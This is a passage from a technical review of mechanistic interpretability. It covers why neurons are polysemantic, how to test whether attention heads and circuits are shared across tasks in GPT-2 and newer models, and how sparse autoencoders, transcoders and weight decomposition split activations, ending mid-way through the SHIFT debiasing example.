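The task itself can also favour mixed neurons. For example, a small ReLU network would naturally multiply x and y by approximating the two squares in the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Some of its neurons would then respond to x + y. Someone who varied x and y separately would conclude that such a neuron has two functions, although it only tracks the sum and the problem has exactly two dimensions. The essay concedes that examples like this don't explain language-model neurons that respond to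 completely unrelated things.

### Features that share a neuron by chance

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Before training, random weights make each neuron slightly better at detecting some features than others. Training strengthens these advantages, so a neuron that starts out as the best detector of both dogs and aeroplanes may end up representing both. Regularisation (a penalty during training, for example on large activations) and noise in the neurons can each cause this.

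With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,024 chance of starting with the same best neuron. We would therefore expect about 32 such collisions, even though the layer has four times as many neurons as it needs. Training can undo a collision if the interference raises the loss enough. But if the two features never occur together and push the neuron in opposite directions, a ReLU reader can separate them perfectly, as in the one-dimensional example, so moving them apart would not reduce the loss.

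### Features that are not straight lines

The model h = Wf assumes that each feature has a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities vary along a curve and some concepts take up several dimensions. If a network arranged the twelve months around a circle, a researcher who assigned each month a direction would count twelve features in two dimensions and report superposition. But the months are values of one quantity, which fits in those two dimensions without sharing them.

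A network could also encode information without using meaningful directions. Mathematicians have constructed networks that pack facts into the binary digits of their weights, but the essay describes those constructions as too extreme for ordinary training to produce. A simpler possibility, raised in a comment on the essay, is that the neuron tracks one concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. To someone who had never studied thermodynamics, a direction that tracked entropy would seem to respond to heat and, for no obvious reason, to the mixing of gases.

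### Tests that separate the causes

| Cause | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | The layer holds more readable features than dimensions. | Count the features that one decoder recovers accurately on new inputs, and compare the count with m. |
| Rotation | Directions are at right angles, and linear readers work even when features occur together. | Calculate the dot products between directions, then read both features on inputs that contain both. |
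| Chance | Features share neurons despite spare room, and the pairs differ between training runs. | Retrain from several random starts, then with a wider layer. |
| Curved features | Intermediate inputs fall along a curve. | Use inputs between two known values, such as "late January", and see where their activations fall. |

Each test can mislead. Overlap alone doesn't distinguish superposition from chance, because two features that share a neuron by accident can have exactly opposite directions. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt from Prieto and colleagues requires overlapping directions and one decoder that recovers every feature, but a few features in a layer with dimensions to spare can meet both conditions. Only a feature count above m shows that the layer holds more features than dimensions. The result also depends on the decoder. In the one-dimensional example, a ReLU decoder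 recovers two features, but a strict test with a linear decoder would find none.

Retraining the network helps show whether two features share a neuron by chance, because chance pairings should rarely repeat. In the arithmetic above, two particular features would start on the same neuron in about one run in a thousand, so chance doesn't explain a pair that shares a neuron in most runs. But superposition is still possible if the pairs change from run to run, because a network with more features than neurons may have many equally good ways to arrange them.

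Widening the layer distinguishes superposition from chance collisions most clearly when the number of features is fixed. Superposition should become unnecessary once the layer's width, m, reaches that number, whereas chance collisions become rarer only in proportion to 1/m. But when Elhage and colleagues doubled the width of toy networks that had far more features to learn than dimensions, the networks learned twice as many features, which shared dimensions just as much as before. A language model probably also has far more features to learn than dimensions, so a wider one could have just as many polysemantic neurons even if superposition caused them all.

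Kong and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, tried a version of the widening test by splitting neurons into narrower ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logic tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, most of all where neurons had been serving many features. The improvement suggests that sharing neurons had lowered the network's accuracy, which a harmless rotation would not do.

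### Evidence from real models

Much of the case for superposition in language models is an argument from plausibility. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people whose names probably make up less than one in a million tokens. There are a great many such facts, and each is rarely relevant. In their toy networks, features shared dimensions under these conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which find many interpretable directions in one layer, add some support. But this evidence doesn't show how the features of any particular neuron came to share it.

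*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) makes the most quantitative argument. It tries to explain why a model's loss, its average prediction error, falls so regularly as models grow. If many directions spread out evenly in m dimensions, the square of the overlap between two of them averages about 1/m. Interference between features adds to the loss in proportion to this square, so this part of the loss should halve when the width, m, doubles. If a network instead dropped the features it couldn't fit, its loss would depend on how common the dropped features were.

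A toy network with 10,240 features behaved as the argument predicts. With strong superposition, loss fell roughly as 1/m for three very different distributions of feature frequency. With weak superposition, loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted their loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^α. They found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, which is near the predicted value of 1, although the gap is more than twice the stated margin of error.

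Liu and colleagues provide only weak evidence about polysemantic neurons. They treated each token in the vocabulary as one feature and measured overlap only in the output head, the model's final matrix, not in the feed-forward layers, where the neurons are. Overlap in the output head is almost inevitable, because more than 50,000 tokens have to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions. We can also learn little from the amount of overlap, since directions chosen at random would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions.

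The match in exponents has other possible explanations. Wider models are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss comes from processing in the layers, which their toy network leaves out. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, object that a network with a single compressed layer doesn't directly describe how a deep network turns inputs into outputs. They trained small language models of 152 shapes and measured how strongly, and in how many shared directions, each model's output responded to changes in its input. Among models of equal size, from 10 to 50 million parameters, higher values on this measure went with higher loss (correlations of at least 0.95), but at 1 and 1.6 million parameters the correlation was slightly negative. The measure combines the strength of the response with its overlap and doesn't count features,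 so we can't conclude from even the strong correlations that superposition caused the loss.

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, provides a more direct test, but again mainly in small networks. Shi and colleagues report that Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on a small classifier exploited the overlap between class directions. When they made the layer wide enough to give every class its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In larger image models, they found only correlations between the attacks and the overlap.

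The essay's author believes that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real models, but acknowledges having no concrete demonstration of the other causes in real models for comparison. Shi and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. A major obstacle is that most of these tests start from known feature directions. Researchers can read these directions off the columns of W in a toy network, but have to estimate them in a language model, where an error in the estimate can look like overlap or hide it.

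## Testing whether an attention head or circuit is shared between tasks

An attention head has more capacity for separate functions than a neuron. A neuron's output is always a multiple of one fixed vector, but a head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions, and what it writes depends on which tokens it attends to. Two tasks can therefore both rely on a head while using different parts of its output. A test for sharing has to show that both tasks need the head and that it does the same thing in both.

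### The procedure

1. Write prompts for each task, and pair each prompt with a similar one that has a different answer. Find each task's circuit by patching, with the same method and cut-off for both.
2. Count the components that appear in both circuits. Compare the count with random sets that match the circuits in size, layer and type of component.
3. Ablate each circuit and measure the damage to its own task, to the other task and to a third, unrelated task.
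4. Test whether circuit A can carry task B. Either ablate everything outside circuit A and see whether the model can still do task B, or make circuit A's heads behave in task B as they do in task A and check that later heads respond as expected.
5. Check whether later components compensate for the ablations, because this can hide a shared head.

For step 1, many researchers use path patching. Ordinary activation patching lets every later component react to the changed activation. In path patching, the researcher picks a sender and a receiver and holds other components at their original values, so that only the receiver reacts. The researcher first finds the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then the heads that feed those, and so on backwards.

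For step 2, the usual measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets of a and b components from a network of N share ab/N components on average. If each set holds a tenth of the components, their Jaccard index is about 0.05.

Matching the layers matters because the important heads for many tasks may sit in the same few layers, which raises the overlap even between unrelated tasks. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) includes a layer-matched test in its study of heads shared by lying and by agreeing with a user's mistakes. The study takes the top √N of a model's N heads for each task, so chance alone gives about one shared head in a model of any size. To count as shared, a head must also write in similar directions in both tasks, which tests part of its function as well as its location.

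These measures all need a cut-off for which heads belong to a circuit. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) avoids a cut-off by ablating each head in turn, measuring how much accuracy drops on each task, and averaging the absolute difference between the two drops over all heads. This works for the paper's small, 36-head model. In a model with a thousand heads, most of them irrelevant to both tasks, the average would be close to zero for almost any pair of tasks.

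### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

In the best-known early comparison, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete a text like "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". In the coloured-objects task, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one.

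In the IOI circuit, some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this signal to make later "mover" heads attend less to "Tom". The mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, so they raise the score of "Anna". A "negative mover" head attends to "Tom" and lowers its score. The coloured-objects circuit also detects a repeated word, the object in the question, and largely the same mover heads copy the answer. But it has "content gatherer" heads in place of the inhibition heads, and these direct the mover heads towards the right colour.

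The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads found in either one, a Jaccard index of 78%. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head were only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the other. Random sets of heads of the same sizes would share about two.

Merullo and colleagues also examined two tasks that they expected to be less similar. In the circuit for predicting a later year, 22% of the components were also in the coloured-objects circuit and 17% were also in the IOI circuit. In the circuit for naming a country's capital, 25% were also in both. These figures exaggerate the contrast with the 78% overlap between the first two circuits, because they include feed-forward layers, which the search for the first two circuits left out. Counting only attention heads, four of the nine in the year circuit were also in the coloured-objects circuit, and four of the seven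 in the capitals circuit were also in both of the first two circuits.

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from an intervention on GPT-2 Medium. The model always answered the coloured-objects question with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

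The intervention required knowing which colours were wrong, so the higher accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong answers was bound to help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, which is more informative because they work mainly through the mover heads. As expected from the IOI circuit, the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

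The experiment also shows that the overlap between two circuits can underestimate how much the tasks share. The inhibition heads did not count as part of the coloured-objects circuit, yet they could perform their IOI function on that task once they attended to the right words. Overlap also underestimated sharing in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The two tasks had none of their ten most important heads in common, but five of the top ten IOI heads, four movers and a negative mover, behaved the same way on both.

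### The same head under two instructions

Two tasks' circuits can also share a head that does something different in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) kept the facts in a prompt fixed and changed only the task. In each prompt, they described a small graph by stating whether each of three arrows (A→B, B→C and A→C) was present, then asked about one or two of them.

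Mohapatra and Bassett changed the task in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B without changing the text. They took the average difference between early activations under "read fact 2" and under "read fact 1", then added this vector when the prompt asked for fact 1, or subtracted it when the prompt asked for fact 2. Both models switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. They then measured how much two fixed heads responded to changes in each fact when the prompt asked for fact 1. Adding the vector raised fact 2's share of the response by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen.

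Each of these heads could be carrying information about whichever fact the question concerns, which would explain the results on both tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the heads have two unrelated functions. A researcher who tested them on only one task would have described them as detectors of one particular fact.

The effect of a head's output also depended on context. Mohapatra and Bassett asked versions of the two models fine-tuned on graph tasks whether two arrows were both present. Each time, they added the same vector to one head's output to change the information about one arrow. When the other arrow was present, the answer depended on that information, and a later head's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when the other arrow was absent. So even if a head writes the same vector in two tasks, its effects on later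 components have to be measured in each.

Neither head alone controlled the switch between tasks. Restoring one head's original output reversed only 0.6% to 1.6% of the change in the answer's logits.

### One general operation or several unrelated jobs

Induction heads perform one general operation that many tasks need, as do the copying heads that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the score of the token that came next, so after "A B … A" it raises the score of "B". In Merullo and colleagues' study, three induction heads contributed to the IOI, coloured-objects and year tasks.

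*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives much more detailed evidence of a general operation in one GPT-2 small head, head 7 in layer 10 (10.7). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

They tested the rule on ordinary web text by removing everything else that the head does. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowered that token's own score, and only if the token was among the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the rest with averages. The share of the head's effect that the rule explains is

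1 − D_rule/D_ablated

where D_rule is the average change in the model's predictions when only copy suppression remains, and D_ablated is the change when the head's whole direct effect is gone. The result was 76.9%.

Copy suppression also explains why head 10.7 lowers the score of the right name in the IOI task, a behavior that looks like a harmful function specific to that task. The mover heads are already predicting the name, and it appears earlier in the text, so suppressing it follows from the head's general rule. The remaining 23.1% of the head's effect could still include other functions.

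Most other heads in GPT-2 small may do several unrelated tasks. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the combined output of its heads. Each latent's direction has one segment per head, and they used each segment's relative length to estimate how much that head contributes to the latent. They examined the ten latents most strongly attributed to each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

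An autoencoder's latents suggested that head 10.2 both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. To check this without the autoencoder, Kissane and colleagues ablated each head in layer 10 in turn on text for both tasks, and ablating head 10.2 increased the loss most on each. This is good evidence that both tasks use the head. Testing a third, unrelated task would have shown whether ablating it increases the loss most whatever the task.

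The 90% estimate is much less certain than the result for head 10.2. It depends on personal judgements about whether ten latents are related, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed patterns at other levels of abstraction. A sparse autoencoder can also split one operation into many latents. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of latents of the form "this particular word comes next by induction", which could be counted as hundreds of functions or as one.

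Heads that perform the same general operation can specialize in different inputs. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 mostly needs a match of at least two tokens, while 5.5 works with one. When they broke longer matches in real text so that only one token still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. A test that used only long matches would not have revealed this difference.

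### Self-repair

Backup heads are one form of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) demonstrated self-repair for whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the model's top answer, then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured again. In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, and late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the answer's score, lowered it less.

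McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than removing only its direct contribution, even though ablation also disrupts later layers.

Backup heads can hide the fact that two tasks share a head. Suppose a head contributes 2 logits to the right answer in both task A and task B. When the head is ablated, backup heads make up for 70% of the lost contribution in task A, the figure that Heimersheim and Nanda cite for one case, but none of it in task B. Ablation then lowers the right answer's logit by 0.6 in task A and by 2 in task B, so a cut-off of 1 logit would include the head only in task B's circuit.

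Copy suppression is one cause of self-repair. Ablating the heads that copy a name leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress, so the name's score falls by less than expected. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main mover heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit and compared every later head's contribution before and after. Head 10.7 and a similar head in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the total compensation. Some of the rest came from backup heads that contributed little before the ablation but promoted the right name after it.

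*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that the amount of self-repair varies between prompts and sometimes exceeds the original loss, so multiplying every ablation result by a constant can't correct for it. A better approach is to measure both the head's direct contribution and the effect of ablating it, and to ablate suspected backup heads along with it. Path patching also helps, because later heads can't compensate while the researcher holds them fixed.

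### Overlap in newer and larger models

Recent studies confirm that circuits for different tasks often overlap, but they also suggest that overlap is weaker evidence than it seemed that the tasks use the same algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. It used two fast approximations to patching, EAP-IG and RelP, which multiply the change in a component's activation by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that component. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples.

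They ablated each circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on the circuit's own task. They then subtracted the average fall on that same task when they ablated the other tasks' circuits, which gave a specificity gap. They did this for circuits made of heads and whole feed-forward layers, and for circuits made of single neurons.

| Units | Method | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Average specificity gap (percentage points) |
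|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and feed-forward layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

With the larger units, a task's own circuit was hardly more important to it than other tasks' circuits. Ablating random sets of components of the same size and composition did less harm than ablating these circuits, especially the EAP-IG circuits, so the damage didn't come only from removing many components. The neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

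We can learn more about feed-forward layers than about attention heads from these results. In the two Gemma models, feed-forward layers made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, but only three were heads, and one of those mostly attended to the start-of-text marker. It is hardly surprising that addition and science questions need the same feed-forward layers, because each layer contains thousands of neurons.

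Circuits overlapped less when the method changed than when the task changed. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, but the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23. Overlap percentages from different methods therefore can't be compared, and Merullo and colleagues' 78% isn't a benchmark for newer studies.

*Weight Patching* (2026), which locates important components by patching weights instead of activations, found less sharing between tasks. Across six instruction-following tasks in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, very few of the top heads or neurons were common to all or most tasks. Being common to most tasks is a stricter condition than being shared by two, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier results. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined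 heads that represent the task in words. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described a task or gave examples of it, and they produced the same outputs in both cases. Similar tasks also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. A head that served several tasks often produced different outputs for each.

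## Splitting activations and weights into single-function units

If neurons and heads serve several functions, researchers can look for other units that each serve only one. Sparse autoencoders split a layer's activations into a sum of directions, each of which ideally has one meaning. Transcoders split the computation of a feed-forward layer, and parameter decomposition splits the weights. Researchers can also train a new network with mostly zero weights, hoping that its neurons will need less splitting.

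### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation vector h of one layer at one token. Its encoder computes the activation of each latent:

z_i = ReLU(u_i · h + b_i)

Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active latents:

ĥ = c + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Here u_i is the direction that latent i reads, b_i is a constant that acts as a threshold, D_i is the direction that the latent writes, and c is a constant vector. D_i is an estimate of a feature's direction, and z_i is an estimate of its value.

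Training minimises the average of this loss over many tokens:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i‖D_i‖

The left term is the reconstruction loss, and the right term is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents at zero. Without the penalty, a wide autoencoder could copy h perfectly using latents that mean nothing. The factor ‖D_i‖, the length of D_i, prevents training from lowering the penalty just by making z_i smaller and D_i longer.

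The penalty also makes the estimates too small. If one latent is active with the right direction and the feature's true value is a, the loss is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate for a feature with a true value of 1 is 0.9. Several later designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k most active latents at each token. BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can use more latents. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged.

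The researcher also has to choose the number of latents, called the width. Nobody knows how many features a layer has, so the choice is partly guesswork. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 32 latents per dimension, or 73,728 for a layer of Gemma-2-2B, which gives the encoder and decoder about 340 million weights in total. Very wide autoencoders also tend to have many latents that are never active, called dead latents. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents died in wide autoencoders until Gao and colleagues (2025) trained dead latents on the error left by the other latents. With this and better initial encoder weights, only 7% died in an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

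### Claude 3 Sonnet and later dictionaries

The set of directions that an autoencoder learns is called a dictionary. Early dictionaries came from very small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on large ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

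One latent was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others for brain science, errors in code and deception. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images although the dictionaries were trained only on text. Changing a latent's activation often changed the model's output to match the latent's description, an early form of steering with latents.

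In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, leaving about 12 million active ones. Common concepts were more likely than rare ones to have a latent, and larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their dictionaries were incomplete and that they lacked a rigorous way to check whether the latents captured the model's computations. Their best-known examples were hand-picked.

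Dictionaries have since become widely available. Google's Gemma Scope includes more than 400, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and Shi and colleagues note that training them took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. But dictionaries have done poorly on some practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary logistic regression did better on average than probes on latents when data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. Dictionaries may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, which this comparison didn't test.

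### Failures and how to recognise them

Splitting occurs when several latents share one feature. The sign of splitting is that these latents are active on separate subsets of a concept's examples and become more numerous as the dictionary gets wider. Narrower latents might reflect real distinctions in the model, but splitting can lower the loss even without such distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data with two features. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents, for penalty weights up to about 7.

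In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs that have its feature, because a more specific latent represents that feature there instead. Suppose perpendicular unit vectors w₁ and w₂ represent "begins with S" and the word "short". The activations are w₁ for other S-words and w₁ + w₂ for "short". An accurate dictionary uses two latents for "short", each with an activation of 1. But if the second latent writes w₁ + w₂, it can reconstruct the activations for "short" equally well alone, and the sum of the latents' activations falls from 2 to 1. The penalty above also counts the length of w₁ + w₂, so absorption lowers it only from 2 to 1.41.

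The sign of absorption is a latent that is inactive on examples where a probe detects its concept. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a case in Gemma-2-2B where a latent for words beginning with S was inactive on "short", while a latent for the word "short" was active. Ablating the "short" latent lowered the score of the correct first letter by more than 6 logits relative to the average wrong letter, and no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. The examples that activated the S latent most strongly would not have revealed the gap, because the latent was accurate wherever it was active.

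One remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct the activations on its own, so general latents in that part can't depend on later, more specific ones. According to Shi and colleagues, this reduced a measure of absorption on first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

Hedging, the opposite problem to splitting, occurs when a dictionary with too few latents merges features that tend to occur together, because merging them lowers the reconstruction loss. The merged latent responds to either feature even when it occurs alone, and a wider dictionary may separate it into two latents. Allowing too few active latents per token can cause similar mixtures. But a merged latent isn't always a mistake, since networks sometimes merge correlated features themselves.

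Changing a dictionary's width can also change what counts as a unit. Leask and colleagues (2025) moved latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one. Adding all the latents that were unlike any in the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by about 10%, so it had missed information. They then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. With about four active latents per direction, it explained 55% of their variance, which suggests that many latents combine several simpler ones. Shi and colleagues caution that this second experiment decomposed only the dictionary's weights, so it doesn't show which units GPT-2 uses.

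Training a dictionary twice from different random seeds shows which latents are reproducible. In a narrow dictionary of 3,072 latents, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in the first run had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in the second. Other studies found less stability. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that unstable latents had weak effects individually but together covered much the same subspace in each run. Two dictionaries could therefore divide the same information differently, so a claim about a single latent should be checked in a second run.

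Curved features, such as the circle that the days of the week form in some language models, cause another problem, because each latent has only one direction. A dictionary may cover such a curve with many latents, each active on a short stretch of it, so a correct description of one latent does not reveal the curve. The sign of this is a group of latents whose activations rise and fall one after another as a quantity, such as the year, changes. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of autoencoder on curved features in Llama-3.1-8B and found that explained variance kept rising long after there were more latents than dimensions occupied by the curve.

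Every dictionary leaves some residual error, h − ĥ. Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained share of variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B as 0.186 + 2.708/n^0.317, where n is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and approaches 18.6% as n grows, although that limit is an extrapolation. The error is partly systematic. They could largely predict its size at each token from the activations, and larger dictionaries mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones.

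Part of an autoencoder's reconstruction error may come from interactions between features. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) added a component to an OpenLLaMA-3B autoencoder to predict this error from the active latents and their products. The component reduced the error by 23%, but weighted sums of the latents accounted for 95.5% of the improvement. This is stronger evidence that the original autoencoder missed linear structure than that the model stores feature interactions.

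### Do the scores depend on what was learned?

Researchers can't compare a language model's dictionary with its true features, so they rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested one such score, explained variance, on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common features.

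They then trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. The "frozen decoder" version never changed the directions it wrote, and the "frozen encoder" version never changed the directions it read. In the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

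On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, these controls scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. When a probe had to identify a concept from one latent, the controls scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. The controls did slightly better on causal editing, with 0.73 against 0.72. This test checks whether one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without changing other facts.

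The soft-frozen control is only partly random, because its directions can still move toward learned ones. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that point, while two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder, a stricter control, scored 0.57–0.62 on causal editing, against 0.72–0.74 for the trained version. But it matched the trained version's 0.70 at identifying concepts from one latent. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance.

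A high interpretability or one-latent probing score is therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions. More specific causal tests can give better evidence. Shi and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of activation patching in indirect object identification by editing only a few latents. In this test, a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

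### Splitting a layer's computation with transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point, but not how the next feed-forward layer transforms them. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it takes the feed-forward layer's input and learns to reproduce the layer's output. Its latents can then replace the layer's neurons.

This makes connections between layers easier to calculate. If latent i is active in one layer, its direct contribution to the input of latent j in a later layer is

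z_i × (D_i · u_j)

For example, if latent i has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.5, latent i adds 1 to the input of latent j. The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every text. With ordinary autoencoders, the path between two latents can pass through a feed-forward layer's nonlinear function, which makes the path's strength change with the input.

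These connections are in the transcoders, so they describe the model only as far as the transcoders imitate it accurately. The evidence on their accuracy conflicts. Shi and colleagues report that Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) found transcoders at least as good as autoencoders in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while the Gemma Scope team found them worse in all six Gemma 2 2B layers it compared.

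Cross-layer transcoders let a latent write to its own layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used them to draw graphs of how latents contribute to an answer, adding error nodes for whatever the transcoders miss. In an 18-layer model, 61% of the weighted paths from input to output avoided the error nodes, compared with 37% for single-layer transcoders. The full graph reproduces the model's answer exactly on the prompt being studied, but only because the error nodes make up any difference. The graph also holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't show why a head attended to one word rather than another.

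### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of simpler parts, W = P₁ + P₂ + …, with the aim that only a few parts matter on any one input. In recent versions, each part is a rank-one matrix, which reads along one direction and writes along another. A part can include pieces of several neurons and attention heads, so it could isolate one of several functions that share a head.

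Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, decomposed a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters into parts. They required the model to keep working when they removed or weakened any combination of supposedly unimportant parts. About 6,500 to 7,000 parts remained in use whether the researchers started with half or four times as many candidates as in their main run. In transcoders trained for comparison, the number of active latents grew with dictionary size, as expected from feature splitting.

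But the decomposition didn't fully meet the method's requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts to remove, and after 320 steps they found combinations whose removal drastically changed the output. Researchers also haven't yet shown that the method works on models with billions of parameters.

Developers can train a network with sparse weights instead of splitting a finished one. They force most weights to be zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections, which are easier to trace. But this produces a different network, and its neurons may not resemble those of the dense model that people want to understand.

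Kong and colleagues divided neurons in their networks into narrower ones, which is a small-scale example of making connections sparse. Shi and colleagues note that dividing the neurons at random worked almost as well, so the benefit didn't depend on identifying which features to separate.

### Removing gender from a classifier with SHIFT

SHIFT is one of the clearest demonstrations that latents can be useful for editing. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then edited it in four steps:

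1. Find the latents with the largest effects on the classifier's output. There were 67.
2. Read the text that activates each latent and the tokens that it affects, and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero. A human judged 55 to be irrelevant, many of them related to gender.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

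The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy among these four groups. Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's output matches gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
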